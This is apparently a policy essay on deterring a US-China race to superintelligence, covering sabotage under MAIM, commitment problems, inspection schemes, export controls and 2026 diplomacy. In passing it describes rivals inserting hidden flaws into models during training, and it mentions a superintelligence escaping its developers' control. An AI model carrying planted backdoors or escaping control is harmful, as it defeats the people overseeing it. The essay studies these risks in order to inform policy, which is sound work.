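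In an AI race, this search may turn up nothing that outweighs the prize. Suppose a leader expects superintelligence to make the regime safe from overthrow, multiply the economy and give the armed forces weapons no rival can match. Sanctions might cost the country a tenth of its income, but the leader expects to earn that back soon after winning. If an enemy sinks the navy, the leader expects to build a better one. The leader would then see the loss of anything an outsider could threaten, except the AI program, as temporary.

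Some losses are permanent, though. Superintelligence might rebuild a bombed city, but the leader can't count on it to bring back the dead, and a leader overthrown by rivals won't enjoy the victory. A threat of nuclear war could therefore outweigh even AI supremacy. But few leaders would believe that another government would start a nuclear war over a training run. They would easily believe a threat of tariffs, but they could recover from tariffs.

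The argument also assumes that the person deciding would receive all the benefits of winning. An investor in an American AI company would make money from a breakthrough but would not personally dominate the world. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if sanctions hurt the economy in 2027 and the breakthrough comes in 2030, he would be blamed for the sanctions while a successor got credit for the breakthrough. Xi has no term limit and identifies his own future with the Communist Party's, so he comes closer to experiencing all the gains and losses himself.

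Even a ruler like Xi needs other people to carry out decisions. US Strategic Command noted that deterrence can be aimed at them too, for example at a commander who would have to execute an order to attack. In an AI program, these people are executives and engineers, some of whom have foreign customers, savings abroad or children at foreign universities. Threatening these interests might make some of them less willing to take part, even though it would not change the ruler's mind.

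A leader may also fear losing power before the program succeeds. Suppose a leader values supremacy at 100 if still in office when it comes, and at zero otherwise. The leader normally sees a 5 percent chance of being ousted each year, and severe sanctions would raise it to 20 percent. If the program needs three more years, the sanctions cut the leader's chance of lasting that long from 86 to 51 percent, and so cut the expected value of supremacy from 86 to 51. If the program needs only six months, the expected value falls from 97 to 89. Such punishment works best while supremacy still looks years away, and sabotage that delays the program makes the punishment more effective.

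But threatening a leader's hold on power can backfire if the leader wants supremacy as protection against foreign enemies. Such a leader will take the threat as proof that the protection is necessary. US Strategic Command recognized a similar danger, that preparing for war too quickly may lead an adversary to attack sooner. A leader who expects an attempt at regime change within two years has a reason to finish a superintelligence before then.

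### Denying the prize

US Strategic Command advised planners to rely more on denial when an adversary has much more at stake than the United States or is very willing to take risks, because such adversaries tend to discount threats of punishment. A regional dictator fighting for survival, for instance, may not believe that Americans would accept heavy losses in a distant country. The deterrent effect of missile defenses depends less on what the dictator thinks of American resolve.

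The advice to threaten denial rather than punishment fits a risk-acceptant leader in an AI race, though a leader who is overconfident about escaping punishment may be just as overconfident that the program will survive sabotage. Denial still has the advantage that a failed program yields nothing, however little the leader minds being punished.

The stakes in an AI race are less clearly lopsided. The United States and China may each expect the winner to dominate the loser. If the stakes do differ, that could help the government making the threat. A country that is behind may be defending its independence, while the country in front would only have to give up a chance at dominance. That changes if the leaders of the country in front also think stopping means ruin.

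A government can also practice denial without attacking anything, by catching up quickly enough to make a rival's lead less valuable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy like any other file. They also expected nuclear powers to be able to protect their arsenals from AI-enabled attacks. A leader who expects rivals to copy every breakthrough and keep their nuclear weapons has much less reason to take risks for a lead.

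But stolen weights alone are not enough. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even with the same models. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher. A country that relies on theft also has to keep stealing, because the original owner will soon have better models.

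### How long sabotage would last

Sabotage is worth threatening only if the damage lasts, and published estimates of how long it would last are rough. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for "months or years". The difference between three months and three years matters a great deal to a leader deciding whether to race.

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, expects sabotage to slow a program rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. He also considers attacks that damage hardware through software. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to several companies,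 and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power.

Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race between governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but he had yet to see even unrestricted cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development. He acknowledged that the sample was small. The outcomes also depend on what the games' designers and players believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

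The parts of an AI program would recover from an attack at different speeds. Buildings and chips are the most exposed and can take a long time to replace. The model weights can survive on a drive in another city, although the owner needs chips to run them. Algorithms survive in code and in the memories of the people who wrote them. A lab that has lost its data center therefore doesn't have to repeat its research, and its second attempt should go faster than its first.

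The owner can also prepare for an attack by spreading the work over many sites or moving it underground. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make programs harder to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a program takes so much time and effort that its owner would become much less competitive. On this view, the threat of sabotage slows the rival even if nobody carries it out. That is plausible in the near term, while the largest training projects depend on a few enormous sites. The threat would do less to slow a government that had already finished its defenses.

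Repeated attacks could delay a program more than a single attack. Suppose a program needs 24 months of undisturbed work, and each year an attack costs it six months of progress. The program then takes about four years. If better defenses reduce the loss to two months a year, it takes about 29 months. To stop the program for good, the saboteur has to strike each time before the owner recovers, which is hard to keep up for years against an opponent who learns from every attack.

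The effects of sabotage might last longer if it destroyed the owner's trust in the model. Delaney suggests that a rival could insert hidden flaws into a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might hesitate to let the model direct weapons or defend military networks. A new data center can be finished by a known date, but engineers may never be sure they have found every hidden flaw. The owner could still use the model for less sensitive work, including research on its successor.

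How long a delay needs to be also depends on the size of the lead. If China is six months behind, a six-month setback to the American program lets China catch up, as long as its own program keeps running. If the United States retaliates with equally effective sabotage, both programs slow down and the gap stays the same.

MIRI's Abecassis thinks the main problem is that a delay is a weak threat against a leader who hopes to dominate the world. To deter such a leader, a government would probably have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which would be a return to punishment and would raise the risk of war. He allows that the chance of losing a huge investment might still deter a cautious leader. Hendrycks and Khoja seek only temporary denial, hoping to hold off destabilizing projects for some years until governments can check on one another well enough to support a more stable arrangement. Repeated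 delays might achieve this if each side kept believing that the next attack would work too.

Policy choices could make the delays shorter. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) urged the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy's aim was to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever got there first. If Washington follows this advice, China will find it harder to deny the United States AI supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want governments to avoid protecting their programs in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A government can't fully protect its own program and also reassure a rival that sabotage would stop that program.

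### Whether anyone would attack a nuclear power's laboratories

A threat to sabotage an American or Chinese program also has to be believable, because both countries could answer with nuclear weapons. Within days of MAIM's publication, RAND scholars Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which examined whether such a standoff would be stable. Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

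They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also thought intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, especially with no obvious threshold for attacking. And a country that finished its superintelligence before anyone struck could use it to prevent the strike. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

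The objections conflict if they apply at the same time, because governments have little reason to be ready to strike at short notice if nobody believes the threat. But both could be true at different times. A leader might dismiss the threat while the rival seems years from superintelligence, then panic when the rival seems weeks away. The threat would then fail to restrain anyone early on and still make war more likely later.

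Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race for the danger of escalation, and add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They also consider threats of low-level sabotage credible, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology in peacetime. A government could then prove its resolve through increasingly serious sabotage before it had to consider missiles.

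This is a good answer for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another, but it is less convincing for missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival protects its program and ignores the early attacks, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps", but they don't say what those steps would be. The attacks that are easiest to threaten credibly are also likely to cause the shortest delays. A leader who knows this can tolerate the small attacks and bet that the large ones will never come.

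Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to Stuxnet and the later American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. These are the clearest precedents, but they are inconclusive because Iran had no nuclear weapons. It could retaliate, but it could not destroy American cities. As Wildeford and Delaney point out, the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering a large attack on American data centers would have to take that possibility seriously, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

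According to a guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, theorists such as Schelling and Jervis thought the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on who has the stronger forces or economy than on who cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. This limits how far one nuclear power can coerce another over matters like its territory or the survival of its regime.

The more a leader values an AI program, the more risk that leader will take to defend it. This is a problem for tailored deterrence, whose advocates want to threaten what each adversary values most. A leader who sees AI supremacy as the only way to protect the regime would take great risks to defend the program, and may also be the leader who most needs deterring.

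In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI has little reason to risk a nuclear war now, but if he is wrong, it has a strong reason to attack while its own arsenal still works. The threat of a large attack is therefore most believable from a leader who thinks nuclear deterrence is about to fail.

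RAND exercises give some indication of how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, but the result fits the idea that beliefs about AI largely determine who would be willing to attack.

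### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

The first claim is that if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will expect to lose almost all its power, either because the Communist Party would fall or because China would stop being a great power. China might expect this because automated research could turn a small American lead into a huge one, and Chinese intelligence would probably foresee that lead growing. A superintelligence that escaped American control would be just as bad for China. But even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and many influential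 people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability that the claim is true at about 70 percent.

Delaney's second claim is that China, expecting this, will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. Governments usually put their own survival first, and China would have little reason to trust promises that the United States could break once it was dominant. But Chinese leaders may fear escalation, see no clear moment to act, or expect to catch up without attacking. Delaney estimates a probability of about 60 percent for the second claim if the first is true.

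The third claim is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might agree to slow its own program in return. But American leaders may not want to look weak, may think China is bluffing after its many past "final warnings", or may continue the work at protected sites. Delaney again estimates a probability of about 60 percent, if the first two claims are true.

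Multiplying the three probabilities gives Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent for the descriptive conclusion, that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The remaining 75 percent divides into a 30 percent chance that China doesn't expect to lose its power, a 28 percent chance that it expects to but fails to cause a six-month delay, and a 17 percent chance that it causes the delay but the United States keeps racing.

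By Delaney's own numbers, there is a 42 percent chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months, whether or not the Americans then back down. He puts that chance at 25 percent, but his second claim already includes a delay of that length. His calculation also leaves out the case that matters most for deterrence, in which the United States expects an attack and never races. He mentions this possibility but doesn't give it a probability.

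If American leaders accepted Delaney's first two numbers, they would see a 42 percent chance of a setback that might last only six months. They would probably race, because in the previous section's illustration, a leader who prized supremacy held back only if the chance of being stopped for good was above 62.5 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, as Delaney acknowledges. Still, even someone who finds the logic of sabotage strong puts the chance well below the near certainty needed to restrain a leader who also dreads falling behind.

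Delaney also discusses the normative conclusion that people who want a good outcome should try to get the two countries to advance slowly together, under the continuing threat of sabotage, because this is the safest likely route to superintelligence. Delaney doesn't endorse or reject this conclusion. Whether it is right depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates.

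People who answer these questions differently will want opposite policies. Someone who favors MAIM could build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They might also stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could look inside or interfere without using missiles. Someone who would rather see the United States win could protect the data centers, spread out the training and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

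### Threats a society will accept

A threat also has to be acceptable to the society that makes it. American officials could not threaten to kill terrorists' families, even if they were sure it would work, because the American public and allied governments would find it repugnant.

Several ways of crippling an AI program would meet the same objection. Delaney lists repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers among the things China might do. Most of these researchers are civilians, and an American president who announced a plan to kill their Chinese counterparts would face outrage at home. Attacking a large data center's power supply could also cut power to nearby homes and hospitals. The public might accept more harm to civilians if it saw a foreign superintelligence as a danger to its survival, but few people see an AI laboratory that way yet.

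Secrecy only partly solves this problem. The government could convey its worst threats privately, but such threats tend to leak in an open society. A large bluff, such as falsely claiming to have corrupted all of China's best models, would be hard to keep up for the same reason. An American president can most easily defend sanctions and limited cyberattacks in public, but a determined rival would have the best chance of outlasting those measures.

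## Making restraint acceptable to the rival

A threat gives a rival leader a reason not to race, but it doesn't assure them that the result of stopping will be tolerable. US doctrine therefore also calls for planners to encourage restraint. According to US Strategic Command, a government can do this by adding benefits to restraint or removing some of its drawbacks.

The drafters' example of an added benefit is India's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. As long as Pakistan doesn't use them, it can expect that India won't either. The pledge barely constrains India, because Indian war plans don't depend on striking first. Strategic Command wants planners to look for bargains like this, in which the adversary gains something that hardly affects American interests.

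The example is less convincing than it looks. Pakistan's generals worry about India's larger conventional army, which the pledge doesn't limit, and that worry is a large part of why Pakistan has never made a similar pledge. They also can't verify the pledge, since India's missiles would look the same if it were false. In August 2019 India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy's future would depend on circumstances.

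To illustrate removing a drawback of restraint, the drafters imagine a limited American military campaign that the enemy mistakes for the start of a larger one. The enemy might then escalate because that seems the "least bad alternative". An American commander could avoid this by changing how the forces operate and making clear that they could do far more damage than they are doing. The drafters add that planners can't relieve a fear they don't know about, and may have created it by accident.

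The main obstacle to restraint in an AI race is that a leader who stops while the other side continues expects the other side to end up dominant. If Washington promised not to sabotage any Chinese data center that stayed below its red line, American companies would still be working toward superintelligence. An assurance that addressed Xi Jinping's fear of American dominance would have to limit the American program too. In 1991 the United States could promise to stop at liberating Kuwait because it wanted little more than that, but a promise to limit its own AI program would conflict with its aim of winning the race.

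### The commitment problem

When a government with a growing lead promises not to abuse it, the promise tends to fail for a reason James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is getting stronger may be unable to commit itself to the settlement. It would gladly promise to be generous later to avoid a war now, but once it is stronger, it has no reason to keep its word, and the weaker side can see this in advance.

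An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Two countries share an income of 100 a year for ten years, and one is about to fall behind. If it attacks now, it can secure half the income at a one-time cost of 100, which leaves it with 400 over the decade (10 × 50 − 100). If it waits a year, its rival will be far enough ahead to limit it to 10 a year. Even if the rival hands over the entire first year's income to keep the peace, waiting brings only 190 (100 + 9 × 10), so the weakening country attacks.

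Both countries would have done better with a deal that paid the weakening country 45 a year. It would have received 450, and its rival would have kept 550 instead of the 400 it gets from a war in which both sides lose the same amount. The deal fails because the rival would stop paying after the first year. If the rival's lead were smaller, so that it could only push the weakening country down to 40 a year, that country could get up to 460 by waiting, and neither side would need to fight.

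The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war, including disputes over prizes that can't be divided. AI supremacy looks like such a prize, since two countries can't each dominate the other. Two rivals could in principle avoid the race by drawing lots for supremacy, if each trusted the other to compensate the loser. On Powell's account, they can't make this deal because nobody could force the winner to honor it.

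Bargaining can also fail when countries are bargaining over a source of power. Fearon's example is Stalin's demand in 1939 for some small Finnish islands near Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Computing power is similar, because a country that gives up chips or closes a data center will be weaker in the next negotiation.

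Hendrycks and Khoja see the same problem with superintelligence. They write that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Even a sincere American president could not guarantee that the next one would keep the promise.

The severity of the problem depends on how much power a leader expects AI to shift, and how fast. A leader who thinks large institutions will take years to make use of better models expects something more like the shift to 40 a year, which ordinary bargaining can handle. But a leader who expects a few months of automated research to settle everything will want an arrangement that doesn't rely on the winner's good behavior.

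### Limits on both programs

Mutual limits can avoid the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. If neither country builds a superintelligence, neither has to trust the other with one, but each has to be confident that the other isn't building one in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to "detect and deny violations".

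Whether a limit is safe depends mostly on timing. Let B be the time a cheater needs to gain a lead that the other side can't overcome, D the time it takes to detect the cheating, and A the time it takes to do something about it, either by sabotage or by restarting a paused program. The limit protects the honest side if

D + A < B

If a decisive lead takes six months of fully automated research, inspectors find violations within two months, and the honest side needs three months to respond, it has a month to spare. If better algorithms cut the time to a decisive lead to four months, the same inspections are no longer fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years is too wide to settle whether inspections would work in time.

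A country that keeps its paused program ready to restart can resume work sooner if its rival cheats, which should reassure it. But the country could also cheat quickly itself, leaving the rival less time to respond. Negotiators would have to decide how far each country should dismantle its program, and the government with more to lose from a surprise will want both programs dismantled further.

Some of the checking is technically feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted data center inspections. To verify a chip's location, a trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a prompt reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips also save occasional snapshots of the models they are training, which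 inspectors could compare with what the owner had declared.

These methods suit a limit on large training runs better than one on automated research. A snapshot can show that a company trained a model it never reported, but it reveals much less about whether people or AI systems designed the experiments. To learn that, inspectors would have to examine how a company's staff work and what instructions its AI agents receive, and companies would resist this for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe gave. Inspectors could also miss hidden facilities. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program, and Western governments learned its true size only when scientists defected.

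The two countries would also have to agree where to stop. If both froze their programs today, the United States would stay ahead. China might accept that lead, which Wildeford and Delaney estimated at about six months, as long as it never grew. A shared ceiling on capabilities would be easier for China to accept because it could keep working until it caught up, but the United States would then lose its lead.

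### Sharing benefits, chips and models

A government could also offer its rival a share of what AI produces, such as new medicines, cheap access to AI services or a portion of the revenue. This might satisfy a leader who mainly wants growth. The offer would be more believable if deliveries began at once and continued in regular installments, because the rival could count what had arrived and resume its own program if deliveries stopped. But installments work only while the rival could still catch up. After that, the country in front could cut them off without losing anything, as the richer country could in the invented example.

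A shipment of chips is a much stronger assurance to a rival than access to a model over the internet. The rival can test the chips on arrival and keep them whatever the sender later decides, while the company that runs the model can end access in minutes. A copy of the model's weights would be as permanent as the chips. But a government can't stop its rival from misusing something it can't take back. Washington would want proof of where the chips were and how they were being used, so it would need much of the same inspection system as for mutual limits.

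Beijing's recent behavior suggests that it may not value such an offer highly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. A better chip might attract more orders, but a government trying to stop depending on American suppliers will be wary of accepting more American chips as its reward for restraint.

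### Guarantees against coercion

The broadest assurance would be an American promise never to use a superintelligence to coerce China. It resembles India's nuclear pledge, and nobody could check either promise before it mattered.

Such a guarantee is more believable if the weaker country keeps the means to protect itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles to two sites each, which left both open to retaliation. Neither had to trust the other's intentions, and each could check the limit by satellite because the radars and launch sites were large and fixed. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

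The equivalent today would be to leave China's nuclear forces able to survive an attack by a country with much better AI. The United States could limit its missile defenses again, and outsiders could verify that. It could also promise not to use AI to hunt for Chinese missile submarines, but this would be nearly impossible to verify because the hunting would happen on computers and in the ocean. China can also protect its forces on its own by building more missiles and hiding them better. Washington would have to tolerate this, and Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, would not like it.

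If Fearon is right that AI won't make disarming strikes possible, China already has most of this protection. It would still have to worry about losing markets, allies and influence to a country with far better AI, but a government can survive those losses and might accept them.

### Several governments with a hand on the switch

Some supporters of MAIM would combine mutual limits with a guarantee that doesn't depend on trust. Governments would put most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities run by an international organization. The organization could cut off any project that broke the agreed limits. Each member country would also be able to monitor the facilities and shut them down on its own, in the extreme case by attacking them. Middle powers such as France and Britain could found the organization and try to bring in the United States and China later.

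Once in place, this system would deal with the commitment problem better than any promise could, because several other countries could stop one that tried to turn its share of the computing power into dominance. The system would also make B longer, since a cheater would first have to assemble a large stock of chips outside the facilities.

The system would be hard to set up because the United States would have to hand over its greatest advantage before it knew whether the system worked. Any of the many governments able to use the switch could also use it for blackmail, for example by threatening to turn off the world's best AI systems in a dispute over trade or territory. The proposal's supporters would put pressure on countries that refuse to join, partly by announcing in advance which AI projects would bring intervention. A government that already feared domination could easily see this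 pressure as an attempt to dominate it.

### Chip export controls

American chip export controls make restraint less acceptable to China. They make it harder for China to win the race, but they also worsen its position if it stops racing, because it would remain behind and short of chips.

The controls became stricter in November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule against renting restricted chips abroad. Data centers outside the United States that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify the end users. Sellers need additional licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The rule took effect on November 16, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

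The argument for the controls is that they delay Chinese AI development. Bessent told CNBC after the trip that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own supply of chips, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, Chinese labs will struggle to run enough AI researchers to automate their work fully, however good their algorithms are. But the new rule shows that the old ones were incomplete, since Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in Southeast Asia that they couldn't buy at home. That makes it hard to tell how much the controls had slowed them down.

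The argument against the controls is that they confirm Beijing's fears. The day after the rule came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

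Beijing would probably protest in these terms whatever Xi privately believed, so the statements are weak evidence. The small number of H200 orders is better evidence, because China gives something up by going without good chips. But a government would behave this way if it expected Washington to cut off its supply again or if it just wanted its own chip industry.

Both arguments can be right, because the controls may delay a Chinese superintelligence while making Chinese leaders more determined to build one, much as the American oil cutoff in 1941 weakened Japan but also gave it a reason to hurry. American officials seem aware of the risk. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have put off restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. He thought Lutnick may have wanted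 to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

As a tool of deterrence, the controls give China no way to win relief through restraint. The Commerce Department says the November rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions, and China can't satisfy that aim by giving up automated research. Washington could change this by offering more licenses in return for verified limits on Chinese AI. But Trump may not be able to guarantee the licenses, and Xi would have reason to doubt that they would survive a vote in Congress. According to Tang, senators have proposed letting Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the House has already passed a bill to restrict remote access.

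### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. In September they set up the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China's State Council wrote "AI". According to China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

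On November 10, Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has committed to slowing down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it. An agreement like this could reduce the danger of an accidental war. But an outsider can't see whether a Chinese or American officer considers a machine's recommendation or just approves it. A country could also obey the rule and still use AI to become dominant.

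These agreements deal with accidents and misuse, which both governments fear and neither gains from. They don't address the fear that keeps the race going, but they could help indirectly. Experts who have compared testing methods will find it easier to design inspections, and a working incident channel lets a government ask about a suspicious project before attacking it.

China apparently wants the dialogue to cover American restrictions as well as safety. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry objected and asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Raising the restrictions there makes sense if they are part of what makes restraint look disadvantageous.

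Much of the warmth at the meetings was personal. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was friendly, but it limited the assurance to Trump's time in office.

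### Proposals to pace AI development

People inside the American labs have gone further than either government. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

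The statement grew out of worry about competition between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off cooperating. In September, a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with compliance verifiable by third parties.

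An analyst in Beijing could conclude from the July statement that many people who build American AI would support limits and want tools that could be used to verify them. But the analyst could also see a reason for China to hurry, because these same people expect automated research to speed up soon.

Amodei made more specific proposals in November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

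David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project objected that Anthropic's own delay would, by their estimate, postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

Amodei's plan would give China some assurance if it became law. A statute applies to every American lab, foreigners can read it, and repealing it takes longer than breaking a promise. The waiting period would also add two or three months to B for each new generation of models. The American lead would still grow, but more slowly, giving China more time to notice a leap and respond. For that to work, China would have to know when the wait had started and whether the company was keeping to it. Evaluators who report only to the American government wouldn't tell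 Beijing either.

### Whether a country that wants to win can reassure its rival

The White House describes its AI policy as a plan to win the race, and Bessent repeated that aim while praising the Shenzhen agreement. He said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official in Beijing who hears the United States say that it seeks dominance and that it won't dominate China will probably believe the first statement, because the spending on data centers supports it.

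The Cold War suggests that some assurance is possible even between rivals with hostile aims, though Strategic Command accepted that deterrence may fail when American aims rule out any outcome the adversary could live with. Soviet leaders said openly that communism would replace capitalism everywhere, and American presidents hoped the Soviet system would collapse. The two governments still limited their missile defenses, because each kept enough missiles to make the other's ambitions less frightening.

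A government could follow that example by giving up the most dangerous form of dominance and competing for the rest. The United States might seek the best AI companies, the most customers and the largest share of the profits, while accepting a verified ban on fully automated research. Xi would not like the result, but he could accept it if he believed that American companies were obeying the ban. To convince him, Washington would have to let Chinese or neutral inspectors into the companies it is counting on to win.

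## Sending the message and having it believed

A well-chosen threat and a fair offer still fail if the rival's leader never hears of them, misreads them or doesn't believe them. US Strategic Command therefore treated communication as a separate task in its 2006 planning paper, alongside moving forces, building defenses and preparing long-range strikes. Officials are supposed to tell an adversary what the United States wants to protect, how it could hurt the adversary, and what the adversary must do to stay safe.

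The drafters thought that how a message is delivered matters as much as what it says. It should reach leaders in their own language, through a source they trust. Leaders also read messages into military exercises, weapons tests and troop movements, even when none was intended.

Deterrence depends on how the adversary understands a message. Beijing understood what the United States meant by sending carriers toward Taiwan in 1996, but other signals are easier to misread. A decade later, the Bush administration planned missile defenses in Europe and said they would protect against Iran. Russian leaders thought the real purpose was to weaken Russia's nuclear forces, and American explanations did little to change their minds.

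Signals sent in peacetime usually matter more than those sent in a crisis. Once a crisis begins, leaders have mostly made up their minds about how far the other side will go, and they may be in bunkers where new messages barely reach them. In an AI race, an early warning is also easier to obey, because a leader who hasn't started the work it warns against can comply without anyone noticing.

### One message, several audiences

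Other governments also hear a warning meant for one adversary, so Strategic Command worried that they would study how the United States deters its adversaries and find ways to avoid being deterred. The intended target can learn too. After 1996, China built missiles that could threaten aircraft carriers, so sending carriers as a signal would be riskier today.

Officials can decide which audience matters most and accept that others will misunderstand. Some American strategists also see an advantage in Washington officials contradicting one another, because it keeps an adversary guessing. Washington sent mixed signals in September 2026. The FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two weeks later Washington agreed to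 a dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Such a mixture might make a cautious leader more careful, but it is bad for assurance because a leader considering restraint needs to know which American official to believe.

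Foreign governments also respond to Americans who don't speak for Washington. In an essay that September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and wrote that it would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. China's foreign ministry, asked about the essay, criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's support for restrictions drew a sharper response than his call for cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States limited China's computing power.

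### Secret weapons and open threats

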